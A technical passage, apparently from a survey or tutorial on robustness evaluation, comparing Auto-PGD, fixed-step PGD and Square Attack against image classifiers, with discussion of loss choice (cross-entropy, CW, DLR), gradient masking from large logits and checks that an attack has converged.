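Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on 43 models trained for l∞ robustness. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They made the comparison with each of three losses: cross-entropy, the CW loss (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one) and the DLR loss (a similar difference, scaled so that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change it).

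Auto-PGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with the DLR loss. This is a demanding test, because an evaluator would have to run all six versions to know which was best. The averages compare Auto-PGD with a single version, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, which was the version that most often came out best:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
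|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The average gain is small because ε/4 is already a good step for most of these models. With cross-entropy, the two attacks differ by half a percentage point or less on 28 of the 43 models, and five models account for about two thirds of the total gain. Results for individual CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 show this variation better than the average does. In this table, PGD has no momentum, the loss is cross-entropy, and each model is named after its first creator.

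| Model | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Carmon | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% |
| Chan | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Mustafa | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |

No fixed step size works well on all five models. The very large step is the worst choice for the first three and the best for the last two. Auto-PGD is best or almost best on four of the five without tuning, and avoiding a bad step size is a stronger reason to use it than the average gain.

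Auto-PGD fails most clearly on the Zhang and Xu model, where it is almost seven points behind. Croce and Hein report that Auto-PGD did worse than PGD mainly on models like this, where 2ε was the best step, and they attribute this to gradient masking. If local gradients are uninformative, small steps achieve little, while PGD with a step of 2ε keeps jumping between distant corners of the ball, which they compare to an informed random search. Auto-PGD starts with the same step but halves it when the loss stops rising, which presumably ends the jumping too soon. Even 62.52% is far too high for this model, because a targeted form of Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss reduced its accuracy to 37.54%.

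Under l2 limits, Auto-PGD did best on four of six models with cross-entropy, five with the CW loss and four with the DLR loss.

### Cycle detection

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) defend the fixed step in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. They noticed that when PGD fails on an image, it often ends up cycling through the same points, like the colour value that alternated between 3 and 5. In their experiments, the loops formed on the boundary of the ε-ball. Some had only two points, and loops of four or more points were more common on CIFAR than on ImageNet.

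In plain PGD with a deterministic model and a fixed step size, the current image completely determines the next one. If the attack returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same sequence forever. None of those images was misclassified the first time, so none ever will be, and the program can stop without changing the result. To detect repeats efficiently, the program stores a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of every perturbation and compares each new hash with the stored ones. This argument does not apply to attacks with momentum, where the next image also depends on the previous move.

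Doldo and colleagues tested this on 12 models from RobustBench, using up to 1,000 iterations and a step of ε/4. Robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection, but the savings varied widely:

- On ImageNet, the number of iterations fell by about 90% for four models and 42% for the fifth.
- On CIFAR-10, it fell by more than 95% for two models and 46% for the third.
- On CIFAR-100, it fell by more than 95% for two models and less than 2% for the other two.

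The running time fell by similar amounts in most cases. In the worst case the hashing made the attack about 2% slower.

The program also stops as soon as an image is misclassified. Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries kept running to the end, which can waste many iterations because the median successful attack needed only two or three.

They also argue that PGD is often accurate enough. On four of the five ImageNet models, the robust accuracy it measured was within one percentage point of the figure from RobustBench's ensemble of attacks, which takes much more computation. The gap was up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100.

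The ImageNet result is encouraging, but five leaderboard models are a narrow basis for a general rule. Croce and Hein tested an older ImageNet network at the same limit, on 1,000 images, and measured robust accuracy of 31.4% with PGD at ε/4 and 27.6% with AutoAttack. PGD can be much further off on a less suitable model, as Pan and Yao's 13-point gap for one CIFAR-10 network shows. A one-point gap is acceptable for a quick check during development, but it can reverse the order of two closely matched defences.

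### Does plain PGD really beat Auto-PGD?

Doldo and colleagues go further and claim that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, which seems to contradict Croce and Hein. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Croce and Hein | Doldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 43, several with gradient masking | 7 CIFAR models from RobustBench |
| Losses | Cross-entropy, CW and DLR | Cross-entropy |
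| Auto-PGD budget per image | 5 runs of 100 iterations | 500 iterations over 5 restarts |
| PGD budget per image | 5 runs of 100 iterations | Up to 500 iterations |
| PGD step sizes | ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε | ε/4 |

PGD gave the lower robust accuracy on five of the seven models. On three models, the two attacks gave similar results: 38.93% for PGD and 38.46% for Auto-PGD, 48.19% and 48.41%, and 59.61% and 58.38%. On the other four, robust accuracy was 7 to 12 points higher under Auto-PGD than under PGD.

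Those four large gaps are doubtful. One of them is for the Carmon model, which both groups attacked at 8/255. Their PGD results agree closely, at 62.02% and 61.86%, but with Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein measured 61.47% using cross-entropy and five restarts, while Doldo and colleagues measured 69.35% using the same loss and, apparently, the same budget. Doldo and colleagues used the Auto-PGD code from AutoAttack and don't explain the discrepancy. The most likely explanation seems to be an error or an unusual setting in their Auto-PGD runs, which could have affected the results for the other three models too.

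Without those four models, the two studies' results largely agree. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, PGD with a step of ε/4 and Auto-PGD usually give results within about a point of each other. Doldo and colleagues chose ε/4 partly because Croce and Hein's results had shown that it works well, so their PGD benefited from earlier tuning that an evaluator can't count on with an unfamiliar model.

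Doldo and colleagues make one fair criticism of the original comparison. PGD may have wasted some of its 100 iterations per run in loops when it could have used them for more restarts. But when they made PGD jump to a new random point after every loop, the measured accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points on any of the seven models. This correction would help PGD in close comparisons but would not make up for a badly chosen step size.

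PGD with cycle detection is a good first pass because it quickly finds adversarial examples for the easy images. Auto-PGD can then attack only the images the model still classifies correctly.

### Choosing iterations and restarts

Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass through the model. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate that PGD with 20 to 100 steps takes about 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once. They found that a network's internal values change little between steps after the first few iterations, so their attack saves time by reusing a layer's old output when its input has barely changed. With the same amount of computation, it was stronger than PGD on three image datasets, especially when that amount was small. Unlike cycle detection, this shortcut can weaken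 the attack, so it suits training and quick checks better than a final measurement.

For Auto-PGD, 100 iterations from one starting point is a sensible first setting, and Croce and Hein use it for the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack. In their results, using five runs instead of one lowered robust accuracy from 44.75% to 44.56% on the Mądry model, from 61.74% to 61.47% on the Carmon model, and from 8.16% to 4.48% on the Mustafa model. Restarts usually lower accuracy only slightly on models with useful gradients, so a drop of several points is a reason to suspect gradient masking and to run more restarts.

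A very large number of restarts can still lower the measured robust accuracy. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports 57.4% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network, and 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps without restarts. An outside evaluator then used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, or up to 100,000 gradients per image, and got 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test images. Croce and Hein later got 54.94% on all 10,000 images with targeted Auto-PGD, using at most 900 gradients per image. The two-point difference could easily come from the choice of subset. For this model, changing the loss and the targets achieved most of the reduction that 1,000 restarts did, with less than a hundredth of the gradients.

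Which of two attacks is stronger can change with the number of iterations, so comparisons should cover more than one iteration budget. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared ACG and ReACG, two related attacks that combine each new gradient with earlier search directions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReACG was stronger up to about 200 iterations and ACG was stronger from 400. On ImageNet, ReACG was stronger at every budget tested.

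### Checking that the attack has converged

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of iterations and continuing until the curve is flat. They also suggest doubling the iterations to see whether the attack succeeds on more images. The number needed generally grows with ε and shrinks as the step gets larger, so a number that is enough at one ε may not be enough at another.

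Auto-PGD's steps shrink on schedule, so its curve in the plot tends to flatten near the end of any run, even if a longer run would do better. The evaluator should therefore compare complete runs with different budgets, such as 100, 200 and 400 iterations. With fixed-step PGD, one long run is enough, and if a loop is detected, further iterations from that starting point are useless.

Robust accuracy is better to plot than average loss, because the loss can keep rising on images that are already misclassified. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) makes a related argument from 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale clothing pictures. Two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 was 8.35% and 68.24%. However, the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the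 two accuracies were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. The study's more useful idea is to record the step at which each image is first misclassified. If this happens only in the last few steps for many images, the attack probably needs more iterations.

A practical check takes three further runs on the images that survived the first:

1. Run Auto-PGD again with twice as many iterations.
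2. Run it with the original number of iterations and four new random starts.
3. Run PGD with a fixed step of 2ε.

Any image broken in these runs lowers the final figure. If the first or second run breaks more than a handful of images per thousand, it is worth increasing that run's setting and repeating the check. If the third run breaks many images that the second did not, the model may have masked gradients, as in Croce and Hein's comparison.

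An attack can pass such a check and still overestimate robust accuracy. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 48.4% at ε = 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced the figure to 26%. Using 50 iterations brought it to 20% and 250 iterations to 10%. More iterations made no further difference, so by the usual test the attack had converged. Yet repeating it three times per image gave 7%. The evaluators then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image far outside the limit and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This lowered robust accuracy to 5%, and a few repeats on the remaining images lowered it to 0%.

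## Choosing the loss that Auto-PGD maximises

Auto-PGD sets its own step size, but the evaluator has to choose the loss, which can change the result far more than the step size. On one CIFAR-10 network with 93.52% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein measured 89.48% robust accuracy when Auto-PGD maximised cross-entropy and 0.00% when it maximised a targeted form of the DLR loss.

### Why an attack needs a substitute for misclassification

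The attacker wants the classifier to give an image the wrong label. The classification error is 0 for images labelled correctly and 1 for images labelled incorrectly. This function is flat except at the boundary between the two regions, so its gradient is zero at almost every image and gives the attack no direction. A gradient attack therefore maximises a substitute loss that varies smoothly and tends to be higher for images closer to being mislabelled.

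Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions in an attack that looks for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, the attack always succeeded with cross-entropy, but the changes were roughly a fifth to a third larger than with the best loss, a difference between two logits. With three other losses, all built from probabilities, the attack failed on many images.

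Carlini and Wagner traced the weakness of cross-entropy to its gradient, which was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example. Their attack uses a single constant to balance the loss against the size of the change, and no constant suits both images. Auto-PGD has no such constant, and under an l∞ limit it uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm unless it is so small that the computer stores it as zero.

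### The formulas

Let z be the logits, y the correct class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on the same logits sorted from highest to lowest. The untargeted losses, which accept any wrong label, are

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

CW = (max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) − z_y

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is positive exactly when the model's predicted label is wrong, a property that cross-entropy (CE) lacks. Suppose a model has three classes, the first class is correct, and the model gives one candidate image the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and another (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). Cross-entropy is higher for the first image, at 0.92 against 0.80, but the model misclassifies only the second. The CW loss is higher for the second image, at 0.11 against −0.29.

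Croce and Hein introduced the DLR loss with Auto-PGD. It divides the CW loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling the logits does not change it. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is right and is positive only when it is wrong.

The targeted form aims at one wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because the target may be the class with the third-highest score. The original denominator would then equal the numerator, so the loss would stay at −1 and provide no gradient. A positive loss means that the target scores higher than the correct class, so the predicted label is wrong even if some other class has the highest score.

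### An example with three logits

Take the logits (10, 6, 4), with the first class correct. The probabilities are about 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ∇zᵢ

The factor on the correct logit is 1 − p_y, or about 0.02. This is small, but the signs are still usable.

Scaling the weights and biases of the last layer by 100 multiplies the logits by 100. Every image keeps its predicted label, so true robust accuracy stays the same. But the second class now has a probability of e⁻⁴⁰⁰, about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which is far below the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format, about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0, and the whole gradient becomes zero.

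| Logits | Stored factor on the correct logit | Stored factor on the second logit | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 6, 4) | −0.020 | 0.018 | −4 | −0.667 |
| (50, 30, 20) | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.667 |
| (1000, 600, 400) | 0 | 0 | −400 | −0.667 |

The middle row shows an earlier and less obvious failure. A 32-bit float cannot represent a number only 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1, so the correct class's probability rounds to 1 and its factor in the gradient becomes zero. The gradient still directs the attack to raise the second logit, but no longer to lower the correct one. This begins when the gap between the top two logits reaches about 17. The rest of the gradient becomes zero at a gap between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware handles very small numbers.

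The CW loss grows with the logits, and its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients. Multiplying the logits by 100 therefore multiplies the gradient by 100 without changing any sign, so an l∞ attack takes the same steps. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough scale could in principle cause problems for the CW loss.

### Defences that worked by enlarging the logits

Carlini and Wagner found this failure in defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains one network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, before the softmax. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities, using the same division. The division is removed when the second network is put into use.

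The second network learns to compensate for the division by producing much larger logits. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Cross-entropy gradients usually rounded to zero, and attacks that relied on them stopped. Carlini and Wagner's own attack, based on a difference of logits, found an adversarial example for every image they tried. On CIFAR-10 the average l2 change it needed for a randomly chosen target rose from 0.33 to 0.60, so the defence did have some effect, but far less than the reported one. (They also found that dividing the logits by 100 again repaired one of the older attacks but not FGSM, and they could not explain why.)

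Croce and Hein isolated the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change the model's decisions, and then ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. The same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy when the logits were smaller.

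On the full test set, the Atzmon model has 81.30% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD reduced this to 79.67% with cross-entropy and 41.16% with targeted DLR. Restarts and step sizes made almost no difference to the cross-entropy result. With five runs each, all six fixed-step versions of PGD and Auto-PGD gave exactly 78.94%, although the largest step was 20 times the smallest. The attacks probably hardly changed the inputs, since such different settings gave identical results.

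The model in this section's opening example comes from Pang and colleagues, whose paper reported 31.4% robust accuracy. That is closer to the 0.00% under targeted DLR than cross-entropy's 89.48% is, but still far from it. For the same method combined with adversarial training, the paper reported 55.0%, compared with 57.07% under cross-entropy and 43.50% under targeted DLR. Croce and Hein did not repeat the scaling experiment on these models, so logit size may not be the whole explanation. The untargeted CW loss also broke the Atzmon and Pang models, leaving them with about 40% and less than 1% robust accuracy respectively.

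A direct check, which takes one backward pass, is to count the gradient entries that are exactly zero at the first step for each correctly classified image. A few zeros are normal, since some pixels may not affect the output, but an image whose gradient is entirely zero has not yet been properly attacked. Large logits are only one cause of gradient masking, so passing this check does not rule out the others.

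### Rescaling cross-entropy automatically

One fix is to divide the logits by a suitable constant during the attack. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loss called MIFPE that does this separately for each image. It divides the logits by the gap between the highest two and then applies cross-entropy, treating the gap as a fixed number when computing the gradient. In the example above, the gap is 4, so the logits become (2.5, 1.5, 1). The factor on the correct logit rises from 0.02 to 0.37, and it would still be 0.37 if the original logits were 100 times as large.

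Their own version, T-MIFPE, also recalculates the best scale at every iteration. They tested both versions with 100 iterations of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step:

| CIFAR-10 model | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% |
| Carmon | 61.60% | 60.47% | 60.67% | 59.73% | 59.70% |
| Wong | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% |

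Rescaling alone removes almost 39 points in the Atzmon row, which confirms the diagnosis. The gains on the other two models are also worthwhile for a single 100-iteration run. The calculated scale improves on the simple one by at most 0.19 points on any model in the comparison, and it was slightly worse on both ImageNet models.

Yu and colleagues attribute the consistent gains to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the Atzmon model but less so for the Wong model, where the CW loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy even though it contains no exponentials and should avoid most of these errors. Rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class receives in the gradient, which would alter the attack even with exact arithmetic. An experiment in 64-bit arithmetic without rescaling would help to separate the two effects.

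T-MIFPE is not a complete evaluation either. On a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with MMA, it gave a robust accuracy of 47.05%, compared with the 39.76% that RobustBench reports from a full set of attacks.

### CW or DLR

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) describes margin losses such as CW as notably resilient to gradient problems. Croce and Hein's results support this for the Atzmon and Pang models but not for every model. When they took the best result for each loss over all their PGD and Auto-PGD runs, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

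The denominator of DLR removes the scale, but it also changes how much each logit contributes to the gradient. In the example with logits (10, 6, 4), the gradient of DLR is −0.056 for the correct logit, 0.167 for the second and −0.111 for the third. The corresponding values for CW are −1, 1 and 0. Maximising DLR therefore mainly raises the logit of the leading wrong class, but also lowers that of the third class. This helps if the leading wrong class can win, but hinders the attack if the third class would have been easier to reach.

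DLR is not always better than cross-entropy. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for Auto-PGD with five runs of each untargeted loss and nine targeted runs. The perturbation limit is 8/255, except for the Atzmon model, where it is 0.031.

| CIFAR-10 model | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Carmon | 61.47% | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Zhang and Xu | 69.36% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
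| Atzmon | 78.94% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| Pang | 85.58% | 0.49% | 0.00% |

Untargeted DLR is about 1.5 points weaker than cross-entropy on the Mądry model, but it avoids the extreme failures in the last three rows.

Cross-entropy is also useful against models with random components. In all nine tests on such models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR. Croce and Hein explain that raising cross-entropy lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. Lowering confidence matters more for these models because an image that only just crosses the boundary may return to the correct label on the next random run.

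### Running one attack for each wrong class

Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack against every wrong class. An untargeted run can settle early on whichever wrong class scores highest, even if no perturbation within the limit would make the model predict that class. Separate targeted runs also try the other classes.

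Croce and Hein target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 in ImageNet. This limit keeps the amount of computation the same however many classes there are.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR on 35 of 36 models. The median reduction over all 36 was about 2.5 percentage points, and the largest was 12.5. The one exception was a model whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes, which makes its gradients unreliable under any loss. Part of the reduction may come from extra computation, since nine targeted runs use up to 900 gradients per image and five untargeted runs use up to 500. For example, the Mustafa model's robust accuracy was 4.54% with untargeted DLR and 1.13% with targeted DLR, but it had already been found to fall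 with more restarts.

On MNIST the result was the opposite, with the targeted attack weaker on six of nine models, stronger on two and equal on one. No difference was larger than 1.41 points, so the choice matters less there, but evaluators still have good reason to run both forms on MNIST.

### Models with two or three classes

Untargeted DLR needs at least three logits, and targeted DLR needs at least four. A model with three classes can therefore use untargeted DLR, and for targeted runs it can use the difference z_t − z_y. Neither form of DLR is defined for two classes. Replacing the missing third logit with the second does not help, because the loss then equals −1 for every correctly classified image.

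In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem when they attacked networks that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is marked or blank. They trained some networks on clear bubbles only and others on a set that also contained ambiguous marks. Several of the networks produced zero gradients, even though none had a defence.

One test ran 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 (a standard convolutional network) trained on clear bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. In a worked example with two similar-looking marks, the first had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of almost 98, and its gradient was zero. The second had logits of 18.5 and −18.1 and kept a usable gradient. A random start does not reliably solve this, because the gradient can be zero at the new starting point too.

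They then kept only the numerator of DLR, which makes their "modified DLR" the same as the untargeted CW loss. It gives up DLR's protection against scaling but avoids the softmax, which was where the gradients disappeared. These are their results for Auto-PGD on 1,000 clear bubbles:

| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
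| | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Modified DLR | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Modified DLR | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

The cross-entropy figures are clearly wrong, even without comparing them to the modified DLR figures. At a limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so a model that can give both labels has a true robust accuracy of zero. Two of the networks also appear to become more robust as the limit grows, which is impossible. With modified DLR, accuracy never rises with the limit.

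A zero gradient is not by itself evidence that a network is weak. Cross-entropy had failed to test the second network at any perturbation limit, but the working attack didn't make it misclassify any images at 4/255 either. The choice of loss also made almost no difference for two of the six architectures, a linear model and a vision transformer called CaiT.

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that Auto-PGD with cross-entropy could not reduce a CaiT ballot model's accuracy to 0% at 255/255, even after extensive tuning. Mahmood and colleagues had earlier reached 0% at that limit on the same architecture with either loss, so a result for one trained network may not carry over to the next. The 2026 study also switched to modified DLR. For each attack and model, it adjusted the settings at the largest limit until accuracy reached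 0%, then reused them for all the smaller limits. This procedure reveals an attack that isn't working at all, but settings that succeed at 255/255 may still be too weak at 4/255, where adversarial examples are much harder to find.

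## Running Square Attack without gradients

Auto-PGD needs a usable gradient, whichever loss it maximises. Square Attack works by trial and error instead. It changes a random square of the image, runs the model once, and keeps the change if the output scores have moved towards a wrong label. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues designed the method to succeed with few queries (*Square Attack*, 2019). A query is one run of the model on one candidate image.

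### Random search on the margin

The attack tries to lower the margin between the correct class and its highest-scoring rival. It does this by random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s:

1. Start from an allowed image and compute its margin.
2. Make a random change and clip the result back to the allowed region.
3. Run the model on the result. Keep the change if the margin is lower than the best so far, and discard it otherwise.
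4. Stop if the margin is below zero, because the label is then wrong. Otherwise return to step 2 until the queries run out.

Suppose the margin starts at 2.0. The attack discards a change that raises it to 2.3, keeps one that lowers it to 1.6, and applies the next change to the resulting image. Because it builds on earlier improvements, random search is far more effective than independent random guesses. If the best margin ever rises during a run, the code has an error.

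Square Attack only compares margins, so multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of its decisions. The large logits that reduced cross-entropy gradients to zero therefore don't affect it, provided that it computes margins from the logits. If it computes them from probabilities that have been rounded to 1, 0 and 0, the margin stays at 1, and the attack rejects every change that does not immediately flip the label.

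### The l∞ version

The first candidate is the original image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, the attack adds +ε or −ε at random to each colour channel. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters over it, are particularly sensitive to these stripes.

For each later candidate, the attack picks a random position for the square and a random sign for each of the three colour channels. It then adds 2ε or −2ε to every value of that channel inside the square and clips the result. Suppose a value was originally at level 100 and ε is 8 levels, so it is now at 92 or 108. Adding 16 gives 108 or 124, and clipping turns both into 108. Each step therefore sets the change from the original image to +ε or −ε in each channel across the whole square, whatever the change was before. Only values close to black or white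 may change by less. For example, a value that starts at level 3 can go down only to 0.

The square can take eight possible colours, because each of the three channels has two possible signs. When the square is a single pixel, one step in eight repeats the colour already there and wastes a query.

The attack almost never tries a change smaller than ε. Andriushchenko and colleagues justify this by observing that successful l∞ perturbations usually have nearly every value at +ε or −ε. Keeping to these two changes also makes the search much smaller, because each colour value can otherwise take up to 17 levels at 8/255. But the attack can miss adversarial examples well inside the ε-ball, like those that FGSM stepped over in the curved-margin example. Running it at a smaller limit as well is a simple precaution, since any adversarial example within 4/255 also counts at 8/255.

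### The size schedule

The attack starts with large squares and moves to smaller ones, much as Auto-PGD reduces its step size. The starting fraction p is the share of the image's pixels that the first square covers. For an image w pixels wide, the side of this square is √(p · w²), rounded to the nearest whole number. With p = 0.05 and w = 224, the usual width for ImageNet, this gives 50.1, so the first square is 50 pixels wide.

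The schedule halves p eight times, and each halving shortens the square's side by about 29%. Unlike Auto-PGD's checkpoints, the halvings happen at fixed points whether or not the attack is making progress. Andriushchenko and colleagues set these points for a limit of 10,000 queries and rescale them for other limits. The last two columns of this table give the side in pixels for two common settings.

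| Halving at (10,000 queries) | Halving at (5,000 queries) | ImageNet, p = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | 50 | 29 |
| 10 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 14 |
| 200 | 100 | 18 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 13 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 4 |
| 6,000 | 3,000 | 4 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 3 | 2 |

The Torchattacks code has a ninth halving, at query 500 of 10,000, so its last squares are 2 pixels wide on ImageNet and 1 pixel wide on CIFAR-10. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) tests the same nine-step list and treats it as the original schedule. The extra halving may therefore come from the original code and be missing from the Square Attack paper.

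AutoAttack uses another variant. Croce and Hein's appendix gives a starting fraction of 0.8 and a limit of 5,000 queries, but uses the schedule designed for 10,000 queries without rescaling it. The run therefore ends after six of the eight published halvings. The squares finish at 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, and shrink from 200 pixels to 25 on a 224-pixel ImageNet image. One more halving would reduce the final sides to 3 and 18 pixels. Small squares make the fine adjustments late in a search, so this setting may be too coarse for larger images.

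### The l2 version

Under an l2 limit, every change uses up part of the total length ε, so the attack cannot set each value independently. It picks two random windows of equal size, erases the perturbation in the second and uses the freed length to strengthen the first. If the windows don't overlap and the perturbation in one colour channel has length 0.3 in the first and 0.4 in the second, the first ends up with length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

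The pattern added to the first window has two centres of opposite sign and fades with distance from each centre. The attack starts from a 5 × 5 grid of such patterns and never uses windows narrower than 3 pixels. The perturbation's length is always ε before clipping to the valid pixel range. If clipping shortens it, the next step can use the lost length.

### Why squares suit convolutional filters

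A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum over a small patch, such as 3 × 3 pixels. A change affects the sum most when it covers the whole patch, at least if its signs match those of the filter's weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square (or the nearest shape to one) fully covers the most filter positions. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square fully covers 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle covers 14 and a 3 × 12 rectangle covers 10. Neither a 2 × 18 strip nor isolated pixels fully cover any.

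The proof concerns the largest possible change in a filter's output. The attack gives every pixel in the square the same sign instead of choosing the signs that would achieve this change. Some edge-detecting filters have weights that add up to zero, so they respond only along the border of a uniformly changed square. The proof therefore explains only part of the attack's success.

Square Attack changes neighbouring pixels in a square equally because nearby derivatives in the input gradient often have the same sign, so the effects of these changes add up. If the signs of the changes were random and independent, their effects would mostly cancel, as they did for the random changes compared with FGSM earlier.

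### What the convergence result covers

The paper also contains a convergence theorem for random search, which is easy to mistake for a guarantee about Square Attack. Let g be the function to minimise, xₜ the image after t steps and δₜ the random change. The theorem assumes that the changes average to zero, that their expected squared length is at most aγₜ², and that for every direction v

E|⟨δₜ, v⟩| ≥ bγₜ‖v‖₂

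where a and b are positive constants and γₜ is the step size. This last assumption means that the random changes must have some component along every direction. With γₜ = γ/√T for a run of T steps,

min over t of E‖∇g(xₜ)‖₂ ≤ (2 / (γb√T)) · ( g(x₀) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ²aK/2 )

where K limits how fast the gradient of g can change. The right-hand side shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many steps halve the bound. A long enough run should therefore pass close to a point where the gradient is zero.

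Square Attack itself does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem has no ε-ball and no valid pixel range, so it ignores clipping. It requires a smooth function, which excludes ReLU networks. Square Attack also breaks the assumption about directions, because it uses one sign per channel. Take a chequerboard pattern of +1 and −1. Any 2 × 2 square with a single sign covers two of each, so the effects cancel exactly and the search cannot move along that pattern at all. (The paper's formula for the pattern, (−1)^(kl) at row k and column l, does not cancel. It presumably should be (−1)^(k+l).)

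Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge these limits and show that a variant that gives every pixel in the square its own random sign does satisfy the assumption about directions. That variant is slower in practice, and even with it, a point with zero gradient may not be an adversarial example, so the theorem does not justify treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness.

### Which design choices save queries

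Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the parts of the l∞ attack separately on a normally trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with 1,000 ImageNet images and ε = 0.05. Every version in the table made the model misclassify all the images it had originally classified correctly, so the table compares only their speed.

| Shape of the change | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
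|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | One per colour value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Random pixels | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per colour value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
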